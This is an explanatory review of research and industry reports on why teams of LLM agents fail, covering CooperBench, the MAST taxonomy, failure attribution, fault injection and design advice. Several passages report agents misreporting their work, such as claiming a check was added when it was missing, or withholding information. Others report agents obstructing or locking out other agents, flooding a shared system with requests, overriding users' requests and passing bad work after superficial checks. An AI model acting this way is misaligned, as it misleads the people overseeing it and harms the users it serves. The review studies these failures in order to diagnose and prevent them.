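To find the causes, Khatua and colleagues read the records of 50 failed runs. They attributed 42% of the failures to wrong expectations, in which one agent had clearly announced its work and the other carried on as if that work did not exist. *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026), an account of the study by Stanford's AI institute, HAI, quotes an exchange in which one agent warned its partner that adding a section of code would create a conflict, because the section contained both agents' work. The partner replied that it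 would add the complete section, including both parts.

Another 32% of the failures were broken commitments. For example, an agent promised to add a check at particular lines and later reported that it had finished, but the check was missing from the merged code. Its partner could not have noticed, because the two worked in separate copies of the code. The remaining 26% were failures of communication, such as an unanswered direct question about which approach to take. The percentages rest on the researchers' interpretation of a small sample, but the examples show that more messages would not have prevented most of these failures, because in the first two groups the agents had already sent the relevant message.

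The most direct remedy for an outdated copy is to let agents fetch each other's changes while they work. According to its documentation, CooperBench offers this option through a shared version-control server. But according to the later version of the study, agents have trouble using such tools to coordinate as they work. Better prompts brought only marginal gains. Khatua and colleagues propose that agents paste the exact form of the functions they promise, agree on insertion points, and test the combined code before calling it finished. Agents in the successful runs sometimes did similar things on their own, but the researchers have not tested these proposals as remedies.

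### Conflicting instructions

The features in CooperBench were compatible, so a pair of agents that communicated perfectly could always pass both tests. When agents serve different people, there may be no result that satisfies everyone. Anthropic also gave agents contradictory orders for the same piece of software, and they often obstructed one another before they reached a truce, gave up or locked the others out.

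Agents with identical instructions can also clash if they compete for something scarce. In another of Anthropic's experiments, agents managed jobs for a system with limited capacity and had no way to coordinate. They all tried to get ahead by sending requests more often, up to 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117. Anthropic suggests a central forum where agents can agree on rules, though its success depends on the prompts and on how readily the model cooperates.

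*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, 2026) studied groups in which each person has their own agent and the agents share a resource, such as a computing budget or the money for a group food order. It tested models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba in four settings with simulated users. In all four settings, the group's results were worse when each user had a separate agent than when one agent served everyone. Depending on the model and the setting, agents stalled as the team grew, overrode other users' requests or made unsupported claims about other people.

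A single agent that serves everyone can read every request in full and decide between them without negotiating. The comparison alone doesn't show which advantage matters more, but the remedies give some indication that it is the second. When the agents shared a budget, appointing a leader and stating the priorities improved the results. Both measures address the conflict directly by settling whose request comes first. Appointing a leader helped more here than in Anthropic's game experiment, where the agents had a common goal and the main difficulty was fitting their work together.

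Group orders went better when a software rule stopped an agent from placing an order until it had read its messages. An agent that orders too early may not know that someone has changed a request. Some failed orders would succeed on a second attempt by luck, so Paliskara and colleagues compared the rule with simply rerunning the failed orders. The rule fixed more orders than the reruns did.

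## What the records of failed runs show

Counting solved tasks shows how often teams fail, but finding out why requires reading the traces, which are the full records of messages, reasoning, tool calls and results. Most later work of this kind starts from *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025), which sorts failures into 14 modes and applies this scheme, called MAST, to 1,642 runs of seven open-source systems.

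### How MAST labels the runs

Six experts read 150 traces from five systems that did programming or mathematics. The traces averaged over 15,000 lines, and each expert spent more than 20 hours reading them. The experts started without a list of expected failures. They noted whatever went wrong and grouped similar observations until further reading produced no new kinds of failure.

Three experts tested the definitions in three rounds. In each round, they separately labelled the same five traces, discussed their disagreements and revised the wording. In the final rounds they reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. That is high, but it comes from a few traces labelled by people who had just settled their differences. Kappa was 0.79 on two systems that were not used to develop the scheme, which is better evidence that the definitions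 apply to other systems.

OpenAI's o1 model then labelled the full set. It matched the experts on 94% of decisions, with a kappa of 0.77. Agreement was high partly because most failure modes are absent from most traces. A labeller that never reported a failure would have matched the experts on about 84% of decisions, judging by the published error rates. The model missed 23% of the failures the experts had marked, and the experts had not marked 17% of the failures it reported. Its labels are accurate enough to compare common failure modes but not rare ones.

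The runs used GPT-4, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Qwen2.5-Coder and CodeLlama. The tasks included writing small programs such as chess or Sudoku, fixing software bugs, solving school and Olympiad math problems, and using apps and websites. More than four fifths of the traces come from MetaGPT, ChatDev and AG2, a toolkit for building conversations between agents. The systems failed on 41% to 86.7% of their tasks, though each was tested on different tasks.

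### Fourteen ways to fail

The table uses the shares from the latest version of the paper because earlier versions have different figures. The shares add up to 100%, so they are percentages of all labels, not of runs.

| Category | Failure mode | Share of labels |
|---|---|---|
| System design (44.2%) | Repeats finished steps | 15.7% |
| | Does not know when to stop | 12.4% |
| | Disobeys the task's requirements | 11.8% |
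| | Loses earlier conversation | 2.8% |
| | Disobeys its role | 1.5% |
| Inter-agent misalignment (32.4%) | Reasons one way and acts another | 13.2% |
| | Drifts off the task | 7.4% |
| | Does not ask for clarification | 6.8% |
| | Restarts the conversation | 2.2% |
| | Ignores another agent's input | 1.9% |
| | Withholds information | 0.85% |
| Task verification (23.5%) | Checks incorrectly | 9.1% |
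| | Checks too little or not at all | 8.2% |
| | Stops too early | 6.2% |

Cemri and colleagues trace failures in the system design category to instructions, roles and workflow. Some of these failures involve repetition. The planner in HyperAgent, a team of agents that fixes bugs, set out to reproduce a fault in a plotting library and later started again with the same plan, word for word. In other cases, the system did not follow the task. A user asked ChatDev for a word game without a fixed word list, but the program it produced had one.

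In an AG2 run, one agent correctly explained that a problem about ribbon and gift bows could not be solved because the problem did not give the amount of ribbon. The other agent kept telling it to continue, in identical words. The repetition suggests that the reply was fixed in the software. If so, a stopping rule would fix the fault without a better model.

In one misalignment failure, a phone agent had the required username format but did not pass it to its supervisor, the supervisor did not request it, and the logins kept failing. In another run, two agents calculated how long a painter needed for the last 7 of 12 rooms at 7 hours each. One answered 49 hours and the other 14. The second agent reviewed the first one's working, called it mostly correct, and still gave 14 as its final answer.

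Some labels are hard to tell apart. In one HyperAgent trace, an agent that searches the code found the cause of a bug and a way to fix it, but reported only where the relevant code was. This was labeled a mismatch between reasoning and action. In another trace, the same kind of agent thought of a possible fix but passed on only the code, and this was labeled withheld information. The 0.85% figure for withheld information is therefore poor evidence that agents normally share what they know.

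Other failures in this category can happen with a single agent. An AG2 team had to work out how much a man spent on goats and cows. It found the right answer, $4,500, but then calculated how much money he had left and submitted that instead.

### Verifiers that pass bad work

Cemri and colleagues found that the agents meant to catch such mistakes often checked only superficial things, such as whether the code compiled or still contained "TODO" comments, even when their prompts asked for thorough checks. A chess program from ChatDev passed review but failed when someone tried to play. MetaGPT's tests for another chess program checked that a knight could make a legal move, but not that the program would reject an illegal one.

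Adding a review stage seems to help. With GPT-4o on the same programming tasks, MetaGPT had 60% to 68% fewer failures than ChatDev in the first two categories but 1.56 times as many in verification. ChatDev has separate phases for review and testing, which may explain why it had fewer verification failures.

Incorrect checks appeared in 25% of ChatDev's failed runs and 20% of its successful ones. A bad check only affects the result when there is an error to miss. Checks go wrong outside programming too. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) applies MAST to agents that estimate probabilities. In one case, the later stages of a pipeline gave a confident estimate without checking whether the earlier stages had found any real evidence. In another, peer criticism suppressed a correct minority view.

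### Why the labels do not give causes

A single run often has several labels. The 200 runs with CodeLlama, a 7-billion-parameter model, averaged about seven of the 14 failure modes, while runs of the same two systems with Qwen2.5-Coder averaged 2.5. The CodeLlama runs therefore have a disproportionate effect on the shares. In this comparison, changing the model removed almost two thirds of the labels, which is in tension with Cemri and colleagues' emphasis on design. Their conjecture that better models alone will not remove these failures may still be true.

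Successful runs also receive failure labels. Cemri and colleagues compared successful and failed runs of ChatDev and MetaGPT, using a small sample of apparently 30 runs per system. Their percentages imply that successful runs averaged 1.0 to 1.1 labels and failed runs about 1.35. They call withholding information and not recognizing when to stop especially "fatal" because both appeared only in failed runs. But the percentages imply that, in each system, withholding information appeared in only one failed run and not recognizing when to stop in only two. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) presents a later scheme that also allows several labels per failure, but it covers only incorrect runs, so it can't be used for this comparison.

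A larger gap is that MAST has no matched single-agent runs, so it cannot show how many failures come from having several agents. Only three of its definitions clearly involve another agent (disobeying a role, withholding information and ignoring input), and together they account for about 4% of labels. The true share of failures due to teamwork could be much higher, since the endless exchange about the ribbon also needed a second participant. But a single agent might also have failed on most of the same tasks. Kim and colleagues' count of error types is more useful here because it includes single agents.

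The systems and models date from 2023 to 2025, and newer designs may fail differently. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) adapts MAST to teams whose agents each keep a private context. It drops the failure types of lost history, restarted conversations and repeated steps, on the grounds that they require a shared process. That seems too strong for repeated steps, since an agent can repeat its own. The paper also adds new failure types, such as a team never discovering that one of its members has a needed ability. Khatua and colleagues read 50 failed CooperBench runs, which cover newer models but only coding tasks.

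### Repairs that helped a little

Cemri and colleagues tried to fix two systems, first with clearer prompts and then by reorganising the team of agents. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved.

| Version | AG2 with GPT-4, school mathematics | AG2 with GPT-4o, school mathematics | ChatDev, small programs | ChatDev, HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 84.8 | 84.3 | 25.0 | 89.6 |
| Clearer prompts | 89.8 | 89.0 | 34.4 | 90.3 |
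| Reorganised team | 85.5 | 88.8 | 40.6 | 91.5 |

In ChatDev, the product officer had sometimes ended discussions before the chief executive agreed. Under the new prompts, only the superior agent could end a conversation, and the tester had to look for unusual cases. These changes raised the success rate by 9.4 points. The reorganised version sent work back for further rounds, up to a limit, until the technology officer confirmed that it satisfied every review. Cemri and colleagues describe this as an added check against the high-level goal of the task. It raised the success rate by 15.6 points over the original.

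The test included only 32 small programs, so these gains amount to three and five more programs. Some of the improvement may be luck. 19 of the 32 programs still failed. On HumanEval, the reorganised team solved about three more of the 164 problems. The extra rounds also use more tokens, and the original system did not get the same token budget.

For AG2, the better prompt asked the agents to verify their solution and told them what to answer when a problem lacks information, as the ribbon problem does. This prompt added about five points with both GPT-4 and GPT-4o. As with ChatDev's role descriptions, a single agent could use the same prompt. The reorganised team had a solver, a programmer and a verifier. With GPT-4, the team's gain was too small to distinguish from chance, and with GPT-4o, the team did no better than the better prompt.

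But in both systems, reorganising the agents removed more failures than improving the prompts did, according to o1's labels of the repaired runs. With GPT-4, the reorganised version of AG2 had fewer failure labels than the version with the better prompt, but it also solved fewer problems. Developers who use MAST to judge a repair also need to count solved tasks.

### Finding the agent and the step

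To fix a particular run, a developer needs to know where it went wrong. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) call finding this out failure attribution, and define the decisive error as the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. Suppose the revenue worker overlooks the sale of the division at step 4, the orchestrator accepts the worker's report at step 9, and the company report is wrong. If correcting either step would have saved the company report, the decisive error is the one at step 4 because it came first.

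The Who&When dataset contains 184 failed runs from 127 systems. Three experts spent 84 hours in total labelling the agent and step responsible for each failure, and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels. GPT-4o matched the labels far too rarely to be a useful tool. The best method for identifying the agent was right 53.5% of the time, and the best for identifying the step was right 14.2% of the time. On the longest records, which had 93 to 130 steps, accuracy for the step fell to nearly zero.

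Newer results are much better. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) presents EMFA, which works backwards from the wrong answer. It traces which earlier outputs each step used, marks where an error entered, spread or was corrected, and looks separately for unproductive loops. This leaves at most four candidate causes. A model then judges whether correcting each one would have made the run succeed.

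In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) simply asked current models to find the error. The table shows the models' percent accuracy on Who&When's short records, which average 9 steps, and its long records, which average 29 steps in the study's set.

| Method | Short: agent | Short: step | Long: agent | Long: step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
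| Random guess | 29.1 | 19.1 | 12.0 | 4.2 |
| EMFA with GPT-4o | 66.7 | 50.0 | 74.1 | 32.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, asked directly | 65.1 | 52.4 | 67.9 | 35.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, asked directly | 61.9 | 46.0 | 78.6 | 39.3 |
| Claude Opus 5, asked directly | 66.7 | 50.8 | 82.1 | 35.7 |

A current model with a plain prompt does about as well as an elaborate method built on GPT-4o. The comparison is rough because Zheng and colleagues' percentages imply only 63 short and 28 long records. A single long record therefore changes the score by 3.6 percentage points. Even the best models pick the wrong step in about half of the short records and three fifths of the long ones.

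Zheng and colleagues also suspect that small models' internal activity contains more information about mistakes than their answers show. They trained a simple classifier, called a probe, on the internal activity of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. On short records, the probe identified the faulty step 47.6% of the time, while the model's own answers reached at most 14.3%. But the probe was trained on labelled failures, so it may have learned where in a record mistakes usually occur. The model's own accuracy rose to 30.2% when the researchers strengthened the link between the parts that attend to the faulty step and the parts that write the answer, which is better evidence for their suspicion.

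Failures are hard to attribute partly because the records are incomplete. Who&When contains what each agent wrote but not what it read. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimate that this makes at least 21% of Who&When's cases impossible to attribute reliably. Their dataset, TraceElephant, has 220 failed runs with complete inputs. An agent that could search these records found the responsible agent in 65.9% of cases and the responsible step in 30.3%. Without the inputs and the description of the system, its step accuracy fell to 17%. Letting it rerun the system from a suspect step raised step accuracy to 33.3%.

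Human annotators did not fully agree on the TraceElephant cases either. Before they discussed the cases, their Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement similar to kappa, was 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step. *AgenTracer* labels failures by replaying runs with changes instead of relying on expert judgement. TraceElephant also includes a single-agent system, SWE-Agent, where the task is to find the faulty component. Accuracy in identifying the step was 29.6%, almost the same as for the two teams, so long records seem hard to diagnose whether or not several agents wrote them.

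The two datasets also use different rules for assigning blame. In TraceElephant, a failure is attributed to a later agent if that agent was responsible for catching the error and missed it. In the company report, this would move the blame from the revenue worker at step 4 to the orchestrator at step 9, if the orchestrator was responsible for checking. The number of failures attributed to verifiers therefore depends on the rule as well as the runs.

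### Planting an error and following it

Researchers can plant a fault in a system, a method called fault injection, instead of searching for the cause of a failure. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) points out that many communication faults are too rare or too dependent on timing to study by waiting for them. In *MAS-FIRE*, Jia, Deng and colleagues (2026) planted 15 kinds of fault in three systems, each running on GPT-5 and on DeepSeek-V3. They altered prompts, rewrote agents' outputs or misdirected messages, then tracked whether the agents noticed the fault, repaired it and finished the task.

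MetaGPT wrote short programs in a fixed sequence of roles. Table-Critic answered questions about tables and had a judge that could send an answer back for correction. Camel paired two agents that shopped on a simulated website. The table gives the percentage of previously solved tasks that each system still solved after the fault. Ranges cover the two models, and in the third row they also cover two kinds of fault.

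| Planted fault | MetaGPT | Table-Critic | Camel |
|---|---|---|---|
| A plan that cannot work | 44–56 | above 89 | not reported |
| Conflicting roles in one prompt | 24–32 | 79–91 | 61–70 |
| A contradictory or vague task | at most 14 | 17–41 | not reported |
| Duplicated, looping or misdirected messages | above 93 | not tested | not tested |

MetaGPT handled the message faults well because its software filters messages before any agent reads them. It recovered from lost information in more than 90% of cases, compared with about 67% for Camel, because its agents could look up the missing details in the shared message pool. Faulty plans did more damage because each role built on the previous role's work. Jia and colleagues conclude that loops with a critic neutralise over 40% of the faults that ruin a linear workflow.

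The direction of that result is plausible, but its size is uncertain because each system had a different task. A broken plan may be easier to repair when answering a question about a table than when writing a program. The researchers also ran each task only once per condition. Some tasks would fail on a second attempt even without a fault, especially for Camel, which solved only 33% to 38% to begin with. No team can be expected to satisfy contradictory requirements, so the low scores in the third row are weak evidence about teamwork.

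Jia and colleagues told the judge in Table-Critic to trust the answering agent unconditionally, then planted errors in that agent's reasoning. With DeepSeek-V3, the system still solved 70.6% of the tasks because the judge often ignored the instruction and objected anyway. With GPT-5, the system solved only 6.3%, even though GPT-5 is the stronger model, because the judge usually followed the instruction and let the errors through.

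## Reports from systems in use

Companies that build agents for customers can observe teams of agents on tasks that last for days and have no answer key, and they know what each run costs. But they rarely give a single agent the same task and budget, and most sell the model, the system or both, so their reports are weak evidence that a team beats a single agent. The reports are more useful for learning what went wrong and what the builders gave up.

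### Two positions from June 2025

In June 2025, Anthropic described the agents behind Claude's research feature in *How we built our multi-agent research system*. A lead agent plans the research and saves the plan to a separate memory, because the software truncates the agent's context once it exceeds 200,000 tokens. The lead agent then creates subagents, which search the web at the same time, each in its own context, and return their findings. If the findings leave gaps, the lead agent can create more subagents. Another agent then matches the claims in the finished report to their sources.

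On Anthropic's internal test, a team of Claude Sonnet 4 workers led by Claude Opus 4 outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2%. One task was to find all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The team found the answer by dividing the search among its workers, while the single agent searched slowly, one step at a time, and failed to find it.

Extra tokens may explain the gain. A better model can't, because the workers ran on the weaker of the two models. Anthropic writes that such teams work "mainly because they help spend enough tokens to solve the problem". On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, token use alone explained 80% of the variation in scores, and the number of tool calls and the choice of model explained another 15%. Kim and colleagues gave an orchestrated team and a single agent the same token budget on the similar BrowseComp-Plus,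 and each solved 32% of the questions.

Anthropic argues for using multiple agents because a single agent cannot always make use of more tokens. Its context fills up, while each new worker starts with an empty one. Kim and colleagues' runs averaged only about 4,800 reasoning tokens, so they are weak evidence about searches too long to fit in one context.

The 90.2% figure also suggests that the test was hard for a single agent. If it is a relative gain in a percentage score, the single agent scored at most 53%, because the same gain would push any higher score above 100%. In Kim and colleagues' results, teams also tended to gain more where single agents often failed.

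Early versions of the system wasted a lot of work. Willison's *Anthropic* (2025), a blog entry that quotes the post at length, reports that agents created 50 workers for simple questions, searched endlessly for sources that did not exist, and distracted each other with constant updates. Anthropic dealt with this mainly through better instructions. The lead now gives each worker an objective, an output format, advice on tools and sources, and clear limits on its task.

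Human testers also found that the agents consistently chose pages written to rank well in search engines over better sources such as academic papers. Extra worker agents would probably not have caught this, because they would have had the same bias.

Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, took the opposite position in the same month. Its co-founder Walden Yan argued in "Don't Build Multi-Agents" that most people should not try to build such systems. jxnl.co's *Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems* (2025), an account of a session with Yan, gives the example of building a clone of Flappy Bird, a phone game in which the player steers a bird through gaps between pipes. *Cognition / Devin*, a summary of the company's principles, describes how the project fails. One worker builds a background in the style of Super Mario Bros., another builds a bird that doesn't look like part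 of a game, and the orchestrator then has to combine the mismatched pieces.

Cognition argues that sending every worker the user's original request is not enough, because a real agent has usually run tools and settled many details before it delegates anything, and those details affect what the request means. Even a worker with the full history would not know what the other workers are deciding at that moment. A worker asked to draw a bird, for example, chooses a style and a size without telling the others. Khatua and colleagues later observed the same problem in CooperBench.

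The two companies were describing different kinds of work. Anthropic's workers only read, so one worker's search cannot damage what another has found. Cognition's workers write parts of a single product. LangChain, which makes software for building agents, drew this distinction when it compared the two posts. According to Plushcap's summary of the comparison, reading is easier to do in parallel than writing. Anthropic had also warned in its post that most coding tasks are a poor fit for teams of agents, because they have fewer parts that can run in parallel and agents were not yet good at coordinating in real time.

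Workers that only read still make unstated decisions. In the company report, one worker may take "last year" to mean the calendar year and another the company's financial year. But the lead agent can compare the two findings before it writes anything, and one more search may resolve the difference. In the game, the workers have already finished the pieces that conflict, so at least one of them has to start again.

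### One writer and several readers

Since then, the two positions have moved closer together. In April 2026, Cognition (2026) announced that "the landscape is different" and that Devin now used several agents for a few purposes. According to eChai Ventures' *AI agents* (2026), a guide for company founders, Cognition's new rule is that extra agents may research or review as long as only one agent writes. Yan's second article still opens with the warning that parallel agents make implicit choices about style, edge cases and code.

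Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, follows nearly the same rule. The main agent writes the code and runs commands itself, and uses subagents to search a large project or investigate a separate question. Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* gives examples such as tracing how an existing service handles logins or finding the shared function that formats dates. These tasks don't require knowledge of the whole project, and the main agent needs only the answer. In its August 2026 experiments, Anthropic also found that agents work together efficiently when they can treat each other as tools, but have trouble when they must treat each other as long-lived peers.

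A reviewer also fits the rule, because it reads the work without changing it. Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems*, a guide for companies, recommends verification as one of the most dependable uses of a second agent. A verifier can test a finished program against its requirements without knowing how the writer built it, so little information is lost in the handoff. The most common failure is what Anthropic calls "early victory", where the verifier approves the work after running one or two tests that pass. To prevent this, Anthropic recommends instructing the verifier to run the complete test suite and to try inputs that should fail. The guide adds that stronger orchestrators, such as Claude Opus 4.5, can increasingly judge their workers' output without a separate verifier.

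Some builders find that they rarely need a second agent. *Building an internal agent* is a software engineer's series about a company's own system. In the instalment on subagents, the engineer reports often thinking the system needed them, but always finding an alternative that felt more natural. The engineer built the feature anyway, mostly out of interest, and eventually used it.

### Tokens, money and time

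In Anthropic's data from 2025, multi-agent systems used about 15 times as many tokens as a chat and single agents used about 4 times as many, so a multi-agent system used about 3.75 times as many tokens as a single agent. The 15-fold figure is the best-known measure of multi-agent token use, but it is easy to misread. eChai Ventures omits the comparison with chats and says multi-agent systems use "roughly 15x the tokens", which most readers would take to mean 15 times as many as a single agent uses.

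People probably give harder questions to a team of research agents than to a single agent, so even the 3.75 figure doesn't compare like with like. Anthropic later estimated that multi-agent systems use 3 to 10 times as many tokens as a single agent on equivalent tasks. It attributes the difference to duplicated background, messages between agents and the summaries that agents write for every handoff.

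The extra tokens are worth buying only if mistakes are costly enough. Suppose a single agent writes the company report for $2 and gets an important figure wrong 20% of the time, while a team costs 3.75 times as much, or $7.50, and gets it wrong 10% of the time. The team costs $5.50 more per report and prevents one error in every ten reports, so each prevented error costs $55. That is worth paying if an investor will rely on the report, but not if nobody will read it closely. The team also needs to be a better use of $7.50 than the alternatives, such as running the single agent three times and comparing the figures.

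Reported effects on speed depend on what a team of agents is compared with. In a 2025 post, Anthropic reported that parallel work cut research time by up to 90% on complex questions. That figure compares a team whose lead agent starts three to five workers at once, each using several tools at a time, with an earlier version that did these things one after another. Anthropic's later guide warns that teams often take longer than single agents, which do less work in total in this comparison. Anthropic concludes that the main benefit of parallel agents is thoroughness. Moonshot AI compared its trained agent swarm with a single agent, and the announcement that Willison quotes gives a reduction in running time of up to 4.5 times. This is the best case, so the typical saving may be much smaller.

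### Dividing work by what each agent needs to know

ChatDev and MetaGPT gave design, programming and testing to different agents. In its guide, Anthropic calls this kind of division often counterproductive, because the tester doesn't know why the programmer made certain choices and each handoff loses more of the reasons. In one of Anthropic's experiments, a planner, an implementer, a tester and a reviewer used more tokens on coordination than on the work. Anthropic has also seen companies spend months building elaborate teams of agents, then find that a single agent with a better prompt did equally well.

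The guide recommends dividing work by context. An agent that writes a feature should also write its tests, because it already has the necessary information. One agent can research Asian markets while another researches European markets. Separate agents can also build a website's frontend and backend, provided the developers first specify exactly how the two will exchange data.

One example in the guide is a customer-support agent that has to diagnose a faulty product. Looking up the customer's order adds more than 2,000 tokens of purchase history and shipping details to its context, most of them irrelevant. A subagent can read these details instead and return a summary of 50 to 100 tokens with the order's status and purchase date. This keeps the support agent's context short, but it works only if someone knows in advance which details matter. If the fault depends on where the company shipped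 the product, the support agent won't have that information. Anthropic therefore limits the advice to well-defined subtasks with clear criteria for what to extract.

In April 2026, Anthropic described five arrangements and how each tends to fail.

| Arrangement | How work moves | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| Generator and verifier | One agent drafts, another accepts or rejects | The writer cannot satisfy the criticism, and drafts go back and forth |
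| Orchestrator and subagents | The orchestrator assigns short tasks and combines the results | A finding never reaches the other worker that needs it |
| Agent team | Long-lived workers take tasks from a queue | Two workers make incompatible changes to the same files |
| Message bus | Agents subscribe to types of event, and a router delivers them | The router drops or misclassifies an event, and nobody notices |
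| Shared state | All agents read and write one store | Agents repeat each other's work or keep reacting to each other's updates |

Ordinary software engineering can deal with some of these failures. For example, a lock stops two agents from changing a file at the same time. But it doesn't stop agents from repeatedly reacting to each other's updates, because every reply is a legitimate use of the store.

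Anthropic recommends that most users start with an orchestrator and subagents, and says that teams sometimes choose an arrangement of agents because it sounds sophisticated. The advice is based on experience with customers, but Anthropic gives no counts, so it is unclear how common this mistake is.

### Folding subagents back into one agent

By October 2026, Anthropic was advising some customers to remove subagents they had already built. Anthropic's *Building agents* (2026), by Diane Sarkis, describes large companies where each department had contributed its own agent, so the system resembled the organisation chart. One company had a dozen specialist subagents behind a single service for customers. The subagents made it hard to keep a consistent tone, and the handoffs between them slowed replies.

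Sarkis recommends folding three kinds of subagent into the main agent: planners, subject specialists, and routers, which decide where a request should go. The main agent has "skills", which are packages of instructions that it loads only when a task calls for them, and it looks up tools the same way. In Anthropic's comparisons at several companies, this design frequently gave better results than a team of subagents or a single agent with one enormous prompt, often at lower cost and with less delay. The feedback on many proposed systems was that one clear prompt, four or five simple data tools and firm checks on the output would cover most uses.

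This is a change of emphasis from the earlier guide, which named specialisation as one of three situations in which several agents consistently do better than one. Its example was an agent with more than 40 tools for managing customer records, marketing and messaging, which confused similar operations until the designers split it into specialists. The guide already suggested trying tool search first, and credited it with reducing token use by up to 85%. If an agent can find the right tool among 40 when it needs it, there is one less reason to split it into specialists.

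KIberblick's *Anthropic rät von Subagenten-Wildwuchs ab* (2026), a German report on the article, lists other problems that Anthropic found in large organisations. Departments built overlapping subagents without common standards or clear responsibility. Each measured only its own part, so nobody measured whether the customer got a good answer. At one unnamed customer, the single agent was about twice as fast as the team it replaced.

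A single agent doesn't remove the conflicts between departments. Someone has to settle their disagreements about what the system should do, whichever design the company chooses. According to KIberblick, Anthropic also warns of the "Frankenprompt", a shared set of instructions to which every department adds its own rules until they contradict each other. Sarkis gives three reasons for keeping subagents: conflicting instructions, measurable harm from an overfull context, and parallel tasks that benefit from fresh contexts.

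Anthropic sells tokens, so its advice to use fewer of them deserves some trust. But it also sells the platform on which customers use skills and tool search, which gives it a reason to recommend them, and it doesn't name the companies in its examples. The case for folding subagents back into a single agent is plausible and agrees with the controlled comparisons, but the size of the benefit is uncertain.

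### Large parallel coding projects

Some of the largest agent teams have worked on programming, a task that is supposed to suit teams badly. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes an Anthropic project from February 2026 in which 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a processor can run. The agents wrote 100,000 lines in two weeks without human help on the code. Their compiler can build a working version of Linux 6.9, an operating system kernel, for three types of processor.

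The system had no orchestrator, and the agents didn't send each other messages. Each agent had its own copy of the project and chose its next task, usually the most obvious problem. To claim a task, it added a text file with the task's name to a shared folder. If two agents claimed the same task, the version-control software forced the second agent to choose another. When an agent finished, it merged the others' changes into its copy, uploaded the result and removed its claim. A new session then began with an empty context. Merge conflicts were frequent, but the agents could usually resolve them.

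This worked well while there were hundreds of separate failing tests, because each agent could pick a different one. Once the compiler passed 99% of the tests, each agent tried to compile a different small open-source program. The method stopped working when the agents reached the Linux kernel, which is one very large task. Every agent hit the same bug, fixed it and then overwrote the others' fixes, so sixteen agents made no more progress than one would have.

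Carlini solved this by using GCC, an established compiler known to work. For example, each agent could compile a different 5% of the kernel's files with the new compiler and the rest with GCC. If the kernel failed, the fault had to be in that agent's 5%, and the agent could compile half of those files with GCC instead to narrow the search. Each agent now had its own bugs to fix, so they could work in parallel again. Later, they also had to look for pairs of files that worked separately but failed together.

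Carlini made the parts of the task independent without changing how the agents communicated. This was possible only because a correct compiler already existed to test against, and a team building something new usually has no finished version to use this way. Most of Carlini's effort went into these tests, because agents with a faulty test will solve the wrong problem.

Some agents had special roles. One merged duplicate code, since agents often rewrote functions that already existed. Others worked on the compiler's speed, the efficiency of its output, the overall design and the documentation. Near the end, new features frequently broke old ones, so Carlini added automatic checks that kept agents from submitting changes that broke existing code. The checks did not fully solve the problem, and Carlini thinks the project nearly reached the model's limits.

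The project took almost 2,000 sessions and cost just under $20,000, or about $10 per session and 20 cents per line of code. The agents read 2 billion tokens and wrote 140 million, about 14 read for every one written. A single agent also rereads its context at every step, so not all of this reading came from dividing the work among agents. But each new session had to learn its way around the project from notes that earlier agents had left.

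The compiler is an achievement, but it has clear gaps. It relies on GCC for one stage of starting Linux on ordinary PCs, and even its optimised output runs less efficiently than GCC's unoptimised output. According to Willison (2026), in *The Claude C Compiler*, Chris Lattner, who created the widely used compiler system LLVM, reviewed the code and was generally impressed. The project doesn't show how much using a team of agents contributed, because no single agent was given the same $20,000 budget for comparison. The model may also explain the success. Carlini had tested earlier Claude models on the same task, and the previous one, Opus 4.5, could produce a working compiler but not one that handled large programs.

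By November 2026, Anthropic was running much larger teams. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) reports that 1,000 agents with general tools and a shared database reproduced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Dozens of agents running an internal model had completed the first such proof in September. Formal mathematics suits large teams unusually well because a proof checker lets an agent build on another agent's result without reading the proof. Each result is also stated exactly, which leaves much less room for the unstated decisions that spoiled the Flappy Bird clone.

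The compiler project lacks a single-agent baseline, but a controlled study from the same month includes one. *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (Zhang, 2026) compared single agents with agents that could delegate to parallel subagents, as in OpenAI's Codex and Claude Code, on building complete programs from a specification. On randomly drawn tasks, the subagents raised the share of hidden tests passed by only about 1 to 5 percentage points, at up to 3.8 times the cost.

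Subagents helped more on hard tasks, but a single agent could often get much of the same gain at lower cost. Some tasks came with a working reference program, which agents could run to see how their own program should behave. When a single GPT-5.6 Sol agent was told in one sentence to start by examining the reference program, it achieved most of the gain. With the newer GPT-6.1 Sol, subagents helped less because single agents checked their own work more.

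In long runs, a single agent that periodically restarted with an empty conversation made faster early progress than one that continued its old conversation. Carlini's agents also started each session afresh, so some of their success may have come from the clean contexts rather than the number of agents. Subagents did produce more modular code, with more files and shorter functions. Zhang concludes that subagents help when a single agent stops checking too early, when a long session keeps editing without much improvement, or when the task benefits from modular code, and that otherwise they mainly add cost.
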